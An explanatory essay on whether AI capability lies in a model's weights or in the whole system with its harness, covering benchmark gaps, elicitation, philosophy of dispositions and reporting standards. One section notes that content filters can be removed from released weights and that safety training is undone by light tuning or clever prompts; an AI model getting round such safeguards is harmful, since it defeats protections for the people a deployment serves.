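# Whether AI capability belongs to the model's weights or to the whole system around them

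## Weights, harnesses and the question of where capability lies

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, report what their models can do mainly through scores on standard tests, or benchmarks. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with one piece of software around the model and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize runs the test, a collection of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. These are the best scores for each set-up, at different reasoning settings. With both at the highest setting, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. The successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a similar gap, 70.3% against 100%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

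Engineers call the software around a model its harness, or sometimes its scaffold. People who study AI disagree about what a gap like this one means. The model may have been able to play the games all along, and the first harness hindered it, or the model and the second harness may together form a new and more capable system. To follow the disagreement, readers need to know roughly how a language model runs and how little of that process the model itself carries out.

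### What the weights compute

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A small program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. The model's weights, or parameters, are also numbers, and a large model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Later rounds adjust them again so that the predicted text follows instructions or works through a problem at length. The developer then freezes the weights, so conversations in ordinary use do not change them.

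Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe the core of a language model as a mathematical function. It takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary, with higher scores for more likely next tokens. Each pass through the network yields scores for only one position in the text. To produce a sentence, separate software has to pick a token based on the scores, add it to the end of the list and run the pass again. A reply of sixty tokens takes about sixty passes.

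The list has a maximum length, called the context window. Anything outside the list, such as yesterday's conversation or a file on the user's disk, has no effect on the scores. The weights do not store a record of earlier passes either. For something that happened ten steps ago to influence the next token, other software must have saved it and supplied it again.

### One bug, from report to repair

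A model's predictions lead to actions when software runs some of the predicted text as commands. Suppose a user reports that a program crashes when it averages an empty list, and asks for a fix.

The harness first assembles a context from standing instructions, a description of the available tools (read a file, edit a file, run the tests) and the user's report, then passes it through the tokenizer. On each pass, the model uses its weights to score possible next tokens, and the harness picks one. The resulting text contains a sentence or two of reasoning, followed by a request, in a set format, to read the file `stats.py`. The request is only text until the harness recognises the format, fetches the file and adds its contents to the context.

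With the code now in the context, the weights give high scores to tokens that spell out a diagnosis (the function divides by the length of an empty list, which is zero) and then an edit that returns 0 for an empty list. The harness writes the edit to disk. The next output is a request to run the tests, and the harness runs them. One fails because elsewhere in the project an empty list is supposed to give "no value" rather than 0. The harness copies the error message into the context, the weights produce a second edit, and this time the tests pass. The next output is a short closing message with no tool request, which ends the job under the harness's stopping rule.

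Both the diagnosis and the edits came from the weights, since none of the harness's code deals with averages. But the harness supplied the file's contents, reported the failed test and allowed a second attempt. Without the tool that runs the tests, the first, wrong edit would have been the final answer. In a larger project, the context window would fill up and the harness would have to cut or summarise older text. If the error message were lost, the weights might well produce the first edit again. A misplaced bracket in a tool request can also decide the outcome, because some harnesses return an error and allow another try, while stricter ones end the run.

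Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, describe this loop in terms of control theory. At each step the system has a state, made up of the full context and any stored memory. The harness turns the state into the context for the next call. Given that context, the weights define a probability for each possible next action. The harness carries out the chosen action, filters the result and updates the state. The weights have access only to the part of the state that the harness includes in the context. The field calls a system an agent if it runs such a loop towards a goal with little or no human oversight.

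### No score without a harness

A score should therefore be reported with both the weights and the harness that produced it. Let w be a set of weights together with their network design, and let h be a harness. The pair (w,h) is a system, and s(w,h) is its score on a stated task and budget. For the bug above, s(w,h) is 1 with the harness that runs tests and 0 with an otherwise identical harness that doesn't.

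The definition must include the computing budget because more computing time alone can raise a score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares three successive releases from each of two model families. To make the comparison fair, it holds the scaffold, the prompts and the computing budget fixed, with a cap of 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, so that only w differs between releases.

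No quantity s(w) exists that leaves the harness out, although most benchmark tables are in effect written as if it did. Harding and Sharadin point out that the core function takes in tokens and outputs scores, so nobody can test it on text without adding a tokenizer and a rule for choosing tokens. Somebody must also turn the test item into a prompt. The item "23 and 34" might become "What is 23 + 34?", or the same question after three worked examples, and the two prompts can give different results.

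The rule for choosing tokens can change a model's accuracy even when the weights stay the same and no tools or memory are involved. The usual rule gives a token with score zᵢ the probability exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, which the user sets. In an invented case, a model is doing arithmetic and has only two serious candidates for the answer, "57" (correct) with a score of 5 and "56" with a score of 3. The model gives the correct answer 88% of the time at T = 1 and 73% of the time at T = 2. If the rule is instead to always take the top-scoring token, the model gives the correct answer every time.

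Some evaluators read the model's probabilities directly instead of sampling outputs. They still need a tokenizer, a prompt and a rule for turning probabilities into scores. So the score of a "bare" model is still s(w,h), with a very small harness h.

Harding and Sharadin concede that the line between w and h is partly a matter of convention. They put the tokenizer and the sampling rule outside the model because evaluators sometimes vary them, even though developers train a model with one particular tokenizer. Their general principle is that a component that stays the same in every evaluation may as well count as part of the model. They also allow that scaffolding can become so elaborate, with many model calls chained together, that the result deserves to count as a new model.

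Evaluators who want to compare models often use a generic harness, a minimal one that stays the same for every model, such as ARC Prize's Standard harness. A native harness is one that a developer built for its own models. ARC Prize built the set-up in which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, so it is not strictly native, but it resembles a native harness because it turns on features that OpenAI designed for handling long conversations with its models.

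### Gains and gaps

A fixed-weights gain is the increase in score, s(w,h₂) − s(w,h₁), from changing the harness from h₁ to h₂ while keeping the weights w the same. For GPT-6 Astra at the highest reasoning setting, this gain is 35.9 percentage points.

Elicitation is the search for prompts, harnesses or light extra training that make a model perform as well as it can. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the best score the same weights could reach under the conditions the evaluator allows. If H is the set of allowed harnesses and s(w,h) is the score of weights w in harness h, the gap is the largest value of s(w,h′) over all h′ in H, minus s(w,h).

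This definition is hard to apply in practice. Nobody can try every harness in H, so the best score found so far gives only a lower bound on the gap. The gap also depends on which harnesses H includes. If H includes a harness with the answers written into it, any weights can score 100%, and the gap no longer has anything to do with the model. Light training changes the weights slightly, so an evaluator has to state beforehand whether the changed weights still count as the same ones.

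To elicit something is to draw out what is already there, so describing a higher score as better elicitation partly assumes where the ability was. The term "fixed-weights gain" avoids that assumption because it refers only to which part changed and how much the score rose.

### Two views of the same numbers

On the weights view, capability is a property of the weights, and a harness reveals it more or less fully. Harding and Sharadin list changes that improve a model's results without retraining, such as worked examples in the prompt, a request to reason step by step, a different sampling procedure, or a different way of splitting puzzles into tokens. They say these changes affect only how the capability is elicited. They compare the model to a man who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery. He may fail in a badly lit room, but he still has the skill, and better lamps would not give it to him.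 On this view, a low score in a poor harness is a poor measurement of the model's capability. The view also fits ordinary speech, since people ask what GPT-6 Astra can do and seldom ask what it can do in a given harness.

The system view takes capability to be a property of weights and harness together. *Stop Reporting System-Level AI Reasoning as Individual Model Capability*, a position paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, starts from two scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions. GPT-5.5 scores 41.4%. GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with tools and several lines of reasoning run in parallel, scores 57.2%, and leaderboards list both as "GPT-5.5". The paper attributes the difference to how the system is put together and argues that the model's name is the wrong label for it. Zhang and colleagues go further for long tasks. They accept that better weights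 make fewer mistakes, but they count recovery from mistakes as a property of the harness because it depends on the feedback the harness provides. OpenAI made a related argument after an earlier model did badly on ARC-AGI-3. According to the technology site The Decoder, the company objected that a benchmark always measures the technical set-up along with the model.

Both sides accept the scores but disagree about when the capability arrived. If it lies in the weights, GPT-6 Astra could play these games nearly perfectly from the day its training ended, and the 62.7% score understated an ability that a better harness later revealed. If it lies in the system, nothing had that ability until someone combined those weights with that harness, and combining them was itself an advance. Commentators are already divided over the result. ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier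 model capabilities", crediting the model, while the headline in The Next Web, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, credits the software for the 99.9%.

Charts of AI progress have the same ambiguity. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) plots the scores of notable models from June 2023 to December 2024, and the line climbs steeply at the end with OpenAI's o3. A note under the chart adds that some of the later models, including o3, had better scaffolding and more computation at the time of the test. Part of the climb therefore comes from h, and whether that part counts as progress in models depends on which view the reader takes. The choice of view also changes what a safety tester has to do. On the weights view, a tester who examines a model before release has to estimate what it could do in the best harness anyone might later build, because the ability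 is released with the weights. On the system view, the tester can vouch only for the system tested, and has to test again if the same weights are put in a new harness.

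## Capability as what the weights could do under suitable conditions

The claim that an ability was in the weights all along requires a definition of ability that doesn't depend on a particular harness. Harding and Sharadin develop one in detail, drawing on an old philosophical debate about what people can do. Roughly, they propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The full definition has to specify what "model" refers to, which conditions count, and what trying could mean for a mathematical function.

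### What the ability belongs to

Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its parameters and architecture alone, so the same network on two different chips is one model. This matches how engineers talk, since they rarely say that GPT-4 can pass a law exam on one processor but not on another. They treat everything else, including the tokenizer, the prompt, content filters and outside programs that run the model's output, as background conditions of the test, like the lighting in a room where someone judges vases.

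Separating the model from the settings and tools it runs with leaves room for tests that read token probabilities and never generate text. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division in its template for describing tests. The template lists architecture, parameters, name and version under "identity conditions", and temperature, tools and token budget under "operational context".

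### Success by accident

On a simple definition, a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds across the task's test items under some set of background conditions. In the notation used so far, weights w have the ability if s(w,h) is high for at least one harness h. Harding and Sharadin call this the "orthodox" analysis and suspect that most machine-learning practitioners use it. It handles failure well, because a model that scores low in one harness might still score higher in another.

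The word "reliably" excludes luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random from the vocabulary. It will eventually print the right answer to any question, but nobody would therefore say it can do arithmetic. An evaluator who drew enough samples and kept only the correct ones could still make it appear capable.

Requiring reliability does not rule out every accidental success. Take the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" A model that follows instructions will give the correct answer without doing any addition. One such success is little evidence of ability, but Harding and Sharadin let a prompting strategy be any function from test items to inputs, so a strategy could insert the right number into the instruction for every item. The model would then score 100% on two-digit addition, and under the orthodox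 definition it would count as able to add, even though whatever computed the inserted numbers did the addition.

Less contrived cases occur in practice. The language model BERT did well on standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using rules of thumb such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. When researchers wrote items on which these rules gave wrong answers, its performance dropped. GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known collection of cause-and-effect pairs before anyone used them to test its causal reasoning.

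Harding and Sharadin repair the definition by adding a condition. In their version, a model is able to do a task if there are background conditions under which its output is reliably correct whenever that output is best explained as directed at the task. They use "trying" as shorthand for producing output that is best explained this way, but leave open whether it is really trying. They propose a test for it that needs only inputs and outputs. The output should change when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant.

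In the prompt "What is 23 + 34?", replacing 23 with 24 is a relevant change, and a model that adds will change its answer from 57 to 58. Rewording the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" is an irrelevant change, and the answer should stay at 57. If the prompt begins with an instruction to output 57, the answer stays at 57 even when 23 becomes 24, so the model was not trying to add. If the prompt instead asks for a random number between 50 and 60, the model may happen to output 57, but replacing "+" with "plus" is then likely to change the output, which would fail the test because that change is irrelevant.

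A model can try to add and still get the sum wrong, as when it answers 56 to the original question and 57 after the change. Separating trying from succeeding lets an evaluator distinguish refusals and misunderstandings from real errors. Suppose a model is given 200 items, ignores the task on 120 of them, attempts the other 80 and gets 76 right. Its raw score is 38%, but its success rate when it tries is 95%. Harding and Sharadin recommend using the second figure, but warn that it becomes weaker evidence as the evaluator discards more outputs.

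The distinction also applies to prompting techniques. Worked examples in the prompt help partly by getting the model to attempt the right task. Asking the model to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed at a task it was already attempting.

The test cannot separate two abilities that produce the same behaviour in all conditions. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, which leaves few if any irrelevant changes to try. Behaviour also never fully determines which explanation is best, so in hard cases researchers may have to examine the network's internal computation.

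### Competence and performance

The definition draws on a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky made in 1965 between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, what someone does with it on a given occasion. Memory lapses and distraction affect how people speak without changing their grasp of grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to a test of whether a model can track another person's false belief. A model that has had only its first round of training may be unable to answer in the format the test requires but still assign a higher probability to the correct completion than to the incorrect one.

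Experiments support the distinction. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested analogical reasoning, reflective reasoning, word prediction and grammaticality judgements with more and less demanding methods. The more demanding methods gave lower scores in all four areas, and the difference was larger for models with fewer parameters and less training data. A generic harness can therefore exaggerate the gap in capability between a small model and a large one.

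Comparisons with people go wrong in the same way. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) discusses an experiment in which humans beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects. The humans had received extra context that the models had not, so the two groups were not tested under the same conditions. The paper also describes a dispute over letter-string puzzles, where models do badly on versions with an altered alphabet. Those versions involve counting, so a model that counts poorly may fail them even if it is good at analogies.

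This works only if evaluators can say which of a test's demands are incidental. Counting, for example, is incidental to a test of analogy but central to a test of counting. Long tasks are much harder to judge. When a harness keeps notes for a model that is repairing a large program, it may be removing an obstacle to a programming ability the model already has. But keeping track of a long job may be part of being a good programmer, in which case the harness supplies some of the competence. The distinction between competence and performance does not settle which description is right, so an evaluator has to decide that before applying the distinction.

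### Filters that hide an ability

The weights view is most persuasive when the harness reduces what the model can do. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect content filter that blocks every output in which the model carries out some harmful task, so the model and filter together cannot do the task. They argue that the model on its own keeps a generic ability to do it, which the filter masks, and lacks only the "deployment-specific" ability, meaning the ability to do it in the setting where people use the model. Anyone who obtained the weights could run them without the filter, which is why this way of describing capability appeals to people who worry about misuse.

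To judge what a model can do in a particular deployment, the evaluator has to say which conditions are fixed and which can vary. In a commercial chatbot, the user controls the prompt and the developer controls the rest, so the test should vary only the prompt.

Training that discourages harmful outputs is a harder case because it changes the weights. A common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer. Harding and Sharadin think it leaves most abilities in place and makes the model less likely to try to use them. It changes the parameters much less than earlier training does, a little further tuning undoes it, and clever prompts get around it. They concede that if the training worked perfectly and no prompt ever produced an attempt, most people would want to say the ability was gone, but that their definition might still attribute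 it to the model, because it could still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They suggest also requiring that some suitable action be practically available to the model, meaning that the model has a reasonable probability of producing it.

On this account, every round of tuning strictly creates a new model, since the parameters differ, but the result can still be evidence about the old one. If a model succeeds at a task after very little further training, the original weights probably had the ability, and the amount of training needed could measure how hard it was to draw out.

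### Glasses and keys

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* that a capability is a disposition, a stable and intrinsic property that concerns what a thing would do in certain circumstances. This gives the weights view a firmer basis in metaphysics. An untouched wine glass is fragile because it would break if struck hard enough, and its material explains why. A model's parameters and architecture have the same explanatory role for its mathematical ability.

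They write a disposition as a conditional probability, p(v | π, θ), where v is the behaviour, π the measurable features of the situation and θ the hidden properties of the system. To measure the disposition, the evaluator keeps the system fixed and varies π. For addition, π might be the number of digits, and the evaluator would get a curve showing how the chance of a correct answer falls as the numbers get longer. A single benchmark score is at best an average over some unknown part of that curve.

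If dispositions are intrinsic, capability seems to belong to the weights. The philosopher David Lewis held that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. Two copies of the same weights are duplicates in every respect that matters here, so they should have the same capabilities even if one runs in a simple harness and the other in an elaborate one.

The premise that dispositions are intrinsic is open to challenge, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006, substantially revised 2018) gives an example from Sydney Shoemaker. His key is disposed to open his front door, but it loses that disposition if he fits a different lock, even though the key itself hasn't changed. One reply is that the key's only real disposition is to open locks of a certain type, which it keeps. Jennifer McKitrick argues that this reply fails and that extrinsic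 dispositions, including weight, visibility and vulnerability, are common. For example, a town can become vulnerable when its garrison leaves, even though every building is still in place. The entry agrees with her and treats the thesis that all dispositions are intrinsic as false.

Some abilities of language models resemble fragility, which is intrinsic to an object, and others resemble a key's power to open a particular door, which also depends on the lock. Adding two-digit numbers without tools depends on little outside the weights. Booking a train on a particular website depends on the site as well, so a redesign could end the ability. A defender of the weights view can reply that the weights keep the ability to book trains on sites of a certain type, just as a key keeps the power to open locks of a certain type. That is reasonable, but it makes the surroundings part of the ability's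 description. The ability to play ARC-AGI-3 games in a harness that preserves earlier reasoning may well be an intrinsic property of GPT-6 Astra's weights, and a defender of the system view could accept this without conceding anything.

Lewis noted in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that two things can be disposed to respond to each other and produce the response jointly. Weights and harness fit this pattern. In the bug repair, the weights were disposed to produce a file request when given the user's report, and the harness was disposed to fetch a file when it received such a request. Each disposition can be intrinsic to the thing that has it, even though the weights and harness produced the repaired program together. Theorists of distributed cognition would attribute the ability itself to the pair.

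Voudouris and colleagues say that a model with tools has different capabilities from the same model alone, and that no choice of subject is correct for all purposes, so they do not treat the weights as the only proper owner of a capability. They do compare a filtered model to a fragile glass in a protective box, and warn against measuring the two together when the aim is to learn about the glass. Their treatment of tools is not entirely consistent. In one place they treat the availability of tools as a possible feature of the situation, part of π, and in another they say it changes which system is under test. The two views disagree on this same point, and calling capabilities dispositions does not resolve it.

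### If any harness is allowed

Philosophers who write about dispositions call the opposite of a masker a mimicker, which makes a thing behave as if it had a disposition that it lacks. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man within earshot who hates styrofoam tears the dish apart whenever he hears that sound. The dish would break if struck, even though it isn't fragile.

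A harness with the answers written into it is a mimicker in this sense. If such a harness counts among the "suitable conditions", even a network of random numbers has every ability. Lewis's answer for the dish was that a fragile thing breaks through a direct and standard process, so breakage caused by the man doesn't count. Nobody has settled what the standard process is for language models. It might include written-out reasoning, a calculator, or a second model that checks the work.

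Harding and Sharadin call such conditions "gerrymandered". They reply that a model that repeats an answer from its prompt is not trying to do the task, so the if-clause excludes this case. This reply works for a crude answer key. An evaluator can change the key's entry for 23 + 34 from 57 to 58 without changing the question. If the output changes to 58, the model was copying.

A result in theoretical computer science strengthens the objection. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) constructs a single transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and proves that for every function a computer can compute, there is a prompt that makes this network compute it for inputs of any length. The prompt spells out a program in a small set of instructions, such as "move one cell left", "write a 1" or "if this cell is 0, jump to step k". The network carries out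 the program one step at a time and keeps a record in its output, which it uses to work out where it is in the program.

The prompt in the proof cannot simply list the answers, because it is finite and there are infinitely many possible inputs. The steps that convert the input and output are too quick to do the computation themselves. The weights were built for the proof and assume exact arithmetic, so the theorem does not show that a trained model could follow such a prompt. It does show that "succeeds in some conditions" is too weak a definition of capability. By that definition, the constructed network can play chess as well as the best chess program ever written, even though its weights contain nothing about chess.

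The perturbation test doesn't clearly settle this case. If the evaluator gives the network a program for addition, its output will change correctly when the numbers change. The output may also change when the evaluator alters a line of the program, which suggests that the network was following instructions rather than adding. But any good chatbot's answer also changes when a user replaces "add" with "multiply" in an ordinary prompt. The evaluator must therefore decide how much of the method a prompt may contain before applying the test. Harding and Sharadin grant in a footnote that ruling out gerrymandered conditions will take some work.

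### Restricting the class of harnesses

A defender of the weights view can make that decision openly. With H again the class of allowed harnesses for a stated task and budget, define the capability of the weights as

C(w) = max s(w,h), taken over all h in H.

The elicitation gap of a measured score is then C(w) − s(w,h). Adding harnesses to H can never lower C(w), because the earlier harnesses remain available. A content filter masks an ability when every harness in H includes the filter, and adding one unfiltered harness brings the ability back.

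What H should exclude depends on the kind of help in question. To limit the information a harness may bring to the task, one sensible rule is that the evaluator must fix the harness before drawing the test items, so that it can't include an answer key made for those items. The rule should also cap the harness's length, because some tasks are small enough to tabulate in full. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a table of all their sums would take roughly 50,000 tokens, well within the context window of many current models. A table for ten-digit numbers would need more than 10¹⁹ entries, but the schoolbook method for adding them fits in a paragraph, so a cap on length excludes tables while still allowing short programs.

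A limit on computation restricts how many steps a program can run. As Qiu and colleagues note, a transformer that must answer without writing intermediate steps cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones. For a task that a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes, performs in t steps, their own network needs at most on the order of t log t tokens of written working. If H allows a few hundred tokens, most of the programs that a prompt could describe will not finish.

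Tools need a separate limit because a tool can do all the work outside the network. If H includes a calculator, C(w) for arithmetic mostly measures whether the weights can produce a well-formed request. If H includes a harness that passes each question to a stronger model and returns its answer, C(w) is at least as high as the stronger model's score.

The invented figures below show how these choices could affect two models that multiply six-digit numbers. Each class of harnesses includes the one above it.

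| Allowed harnesses (H) | C(w), model A | C(w), model B |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt, immediate answer, no tools | 12% | 5% |
| Also up to 2,000 tokens of written working | 55% | 70% |
| Also a long prompt that explains a method | 88% | 74% |
| Also a calculator | 100% | 100% |

Model A leads in the first row, model B in the second and model A again in the third, and the two models tie when they have a calculator. It makes no sense to ask which model is better at multiplication until someone chooses H. GPT-6 Astra's C(w) on ARC-AGI-3 also depends on H. With each harness at its best reasoning setting, it is 62.7% if H contains only ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% if H also contains the other harness.

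*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes choosing H by separating scaffolds that extend an ability from scaffolds that substitute for a missing one. It describes two hypothetical systems that both score 80% at retrieving facts. One keeps the facts in a 200,000-token context window, and its score falls to 45% when the window shrinks and to 20% when it is removed. The other uses a search tool and does somewhat worse without it, but its score does not fall sharply. Only the search tool would count as a real extension. The test is useful when the ability is lasting memory, but it would give absurd results for reading, since nobody can answer questions about a document after it has been taken away. The evaluator has to define the ability before a drop in score can show that it was missing.

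Because the definition takes a maximum over harnesses, the best observed score also tends to overstate the true success rate. Suppose an evaluator tries 100 equally good harnesses, each with a true success rate of 50%, on a test of 100 items. Chance alone moves each score by about five points, and if the errors are independent, the best score will be around 62%. The evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the harness on one set of items and reporting its score on another. Even then, the reported score is only a lower bound on C(w).

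With H fixed, C(w) depends only on the weights, and in that sense the weights view survives the objection, but someone has to choose H. Harding and Sharadin face a similar problem, because they concede that the model's own boundaries are largely conventional. Their "fixed point" rule counts whatever stays the same in every evaluation as part of the model. ARC Prize varied the harness around GPT-6 Astra, so under this rule the harness lies outside the model. But a customer-service assistant that always runs with the same instructions and the same search tool would be a single model, tool included. And when a company rents out a model with hidden instructions that customers cannot remove, the customers have a larger model to evaluate than the company's own engineers do. Harding and Sharadin go further when they remark that very complex scaffolding makes a new model. They thereby concede most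 of what the system view claims about such cases, and they do not say how complex the scaffolding has to be.

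## Capability as what the whole system does

Defenders of the system view count ordinary harnesses as part of the thing that has the capability, as Harding and Sharadin do with very complex scaffolding. They give three independent arguments, based on how tests work, how causes combine, and what some philosophers have concluded about human thinking.

### Scores under a model's name

Every test runs a whole system, so a score reported under a model's name credits the model with work that other parts helped to do. *Stop Reporting System-Level AI Reasoning as Individual Model Capability* makes this argument using the scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, which were 41.4% and 57.2%. A leading score on a reasoning test may depend on extra computation at answer time, tools, and verifiers, which check candidate answers. The paper sorts systems with such components into four levels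 of complexity. Its pilot audit of 26 entries on 11 benchmarks found that undisclosed use of these components was pervasive. The sample is too small to show how common the practice is across the field, but a single undisclosed tool is enough to make a comparison between two models unreliable.

Developers also change their testing methods between releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an online essay, describes how OpenAI's methods changed on AIME, a mathematics competition. OpenAI took a majority vote over 64 attempts for o1 and over 8 for o3, both without tools. By GPT-5 it had apparently dropped the vote and added tools. Anthropic switched between averaging 5 and 10 trials on a science test. Changing the number of trials mostly affects the average's precision, whereas voting and tools change what the test measures.

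Zhang and colleagues point out that people use the same score to compare models, to track the field's progress and to decide which agent to deploy. They consider only the last use well defined. Someone who deploys an agent gets the weights and the harness together, so the combined score is what matters.

*AI as systems, not just models* goes further and holds that "math capability" is not a property of the model, because a model's outputs depend entirely on its prompts and other inputs. That doesn't follow, since an object can have a disposition, such as fragility, that shows only under the right conditions. A defender of the weights view can agree that 57.2% is GPT-5.5 Pro's score as a system but add that the capability of the weights is a different quantity, such as the maximum C(w) over a stated class of harnesses.

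*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI for cyberattacks, even presupposes something like this. It objects that a single score for model and scaffold together does not measure the model, and recommends reporting the model's marginal contribution separately. The argument from testing therefore shows that many scores are mislabeled, but it does not settle whether weights have capabilities of their own.

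### Disclosing the harness

Both sides can accept a practical demand from Zhang and colleagues, who argue that comparisons of models on long tasks are valid only if evaluators disclose the harness and either keep it the same for every model or vary it deliberately and report the effect. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one shared harness. Switching to Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45.9% to 55.4%, a gain about twice the gap between the best and worst of the six models. Averaging over more benchmarks would not solve the problem, because each comes with its own harness and the effects may not cancel out.

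A useful disclosure has to cover more than the harness's name. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) asks for the process that generates candidate answers, the rules for combining them and for stopping, the exact quantity that the score estimates, and its uncertainty. The ICML paper's own minimum standard is a protocol called SCRP, which relates scores to the computation behind them. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes a protocol with the same abbreviation, and approximates the computation spent on one question as

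C_total ≈ 2·P_policy·T_policy + 2·P_eval·T_eval + C_verify.

P is a model's number of parameters and T the number of tokens it processes. "Policy" marks the model that writes answers, "eval" marks the model that judges them, and C_verify covers any other checking. The factor of 2 is there because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. If a model with 100 billion parameters writes one answer of 10,000 tokens, it performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. If it writes eight such answers and a judge of the same size reads all of them, the total is 3.2 × 10¹⁶, or 16 times as many. A leaderboard that lists both results under the model's name doesn't show that difference.

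*FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark for computer-science research and development, discloses each agent's harness, harness version, reasoning effort and output limit, leaving a blank wherever the evaluators could not confirm a value. Some settings have no single value to list. For example, a harness called Pi resets the output limit of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at every call to whatever room remains in the context window.

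Some researchers expect the problem to fade because better models will manage their own context and recover from mistakes. Zhang and colleagues answer that as Anthropic's models improved, the company redesigned parts of Claude Code rather than removing them. This evidence covers only the models so far, so it is a weak basis for predictions about later ones.

### When neither part has a share

Even when a report discloses which system produced a score, readers can't tell how much each part contributed. According to the argument from causes, there is often no correct way to divide the score among the parts. The invented scores below illustrate why.

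| | Simple loop | Loop that also runs tests |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker weights | 20% | 20% |
| Stronger weights | 30% | 70% |

Only the stronger weights can make use of a test report. A developer who upgrades both parts gains 50 points. If the new weights come first, they add 10 points and the new harness then adds 40. If the new harness comes first, it adds nothing and the new weights then add all 50. Nothing about the finished system favours one order over the other. If the new harness had added 15 points to both sets of weights, the order would make no difference and each part would have a definite share of the gain. The argument applies only where weights and harness interact. Zhang and colleagues expect such interaction to be common, since a harness that makes a model check its work should help an overconfident model more than a cautious one.

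*The Library Theorem* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this view. It pairs a transformer of limited capacity with an indexed external store and derives an exponential advantage that neither has alone. Indexes generally provide this kind of advantage. Searching a sorted list of a million entries by halving it at each step takes about 20 steps, while reading through it could take a million. The paper calls the pair "a different cognitive system" rather than a transformer with a tool. But the advantage disappears if the model ignores the index and answers from what it learned in training.

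The argument also counts against some supporters of the system view. Zhang and colleagues credit recovery from errors to the harness, but in the earlier bug repair the weights produced the second edit, so the recovery came from the harness and the weights together.

Defenders of the weights view can reply that one set of weights often succeeds in many harnesses. If the same weights do well in a chat window, a coding tool and a game-playing loop that have little code in common, the weights are the natural explanation. But one harness can also help many models. Zhang and colleagues report that one search tool added 2.1 to 2.2 points across several models, and that harnesses tuned automatically on one family of models also helped others. By the same reasoning, those gains belong to the harness.

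Good weights can answer many questions with little more than a tokenizer and a sampling rule, whereas random weights achieve nothing even in a good harness, unless the harness does the task itself. It is reasonable to credit the weights when a success recurs in almost any harness, and to credit the weights and harness together when it appears only with a particular combination of the two.

### Whether tool use vindicates hybrid AI

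The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus credits much of a system's capability to the ordinary software around the model. He has argued for decades for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks, trained on examples, with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he notes that OpenAI's o3 can write Python code and pass it to an interpreter. The interpreter is a symbolic program, so the combination is a hybrid, and he thinks its success vindicates hybrids rather than language models alone.

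Marcus's main evidence comes from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. A graph of scores on Humanity's Last Exam showed the gains from more training levelling off, while tools raised scores sharply. He also cites the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving rings between pegs. Models that could not use code broke down at eight rings, and another group got much better results by letting models write programs. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* later extended the argument to Claude Code, after its source code leaked. Marcus found a central file of 3,167 lines, largely one big conditional with 486 branch points, and concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

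This describes the systems correctly, and defenders of the system view would accept it, but it is much weaker as a claim about what deserves credit for the capability. Python interpreters are decades old and available to every developer, so they cannot explain why recent models solve problems that earlier ones could not. The change is in the weights that write the programs. Marcus concedes part of this when he observes that the neural network still produces the code, and that the code gets worse on problems unlike the training examples. The levelling-off was not a permanent limit either, since GPT-5.5 later reached 41.4% on the same exam without the Pro version's tools.

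The definition is also too broad to support the conclusion about Claude Code. Almost every harness contains ordinary if-then code, including the shared one in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro. That system was already a hybrid by Marcus's definition, so being a hybrid cannot account for the further rise to 55.4%. The leaked file shows what Claude Code contains, but measuring the file's contribution would require running the same weights with and without it, and then trying weaker weights in the same harness.

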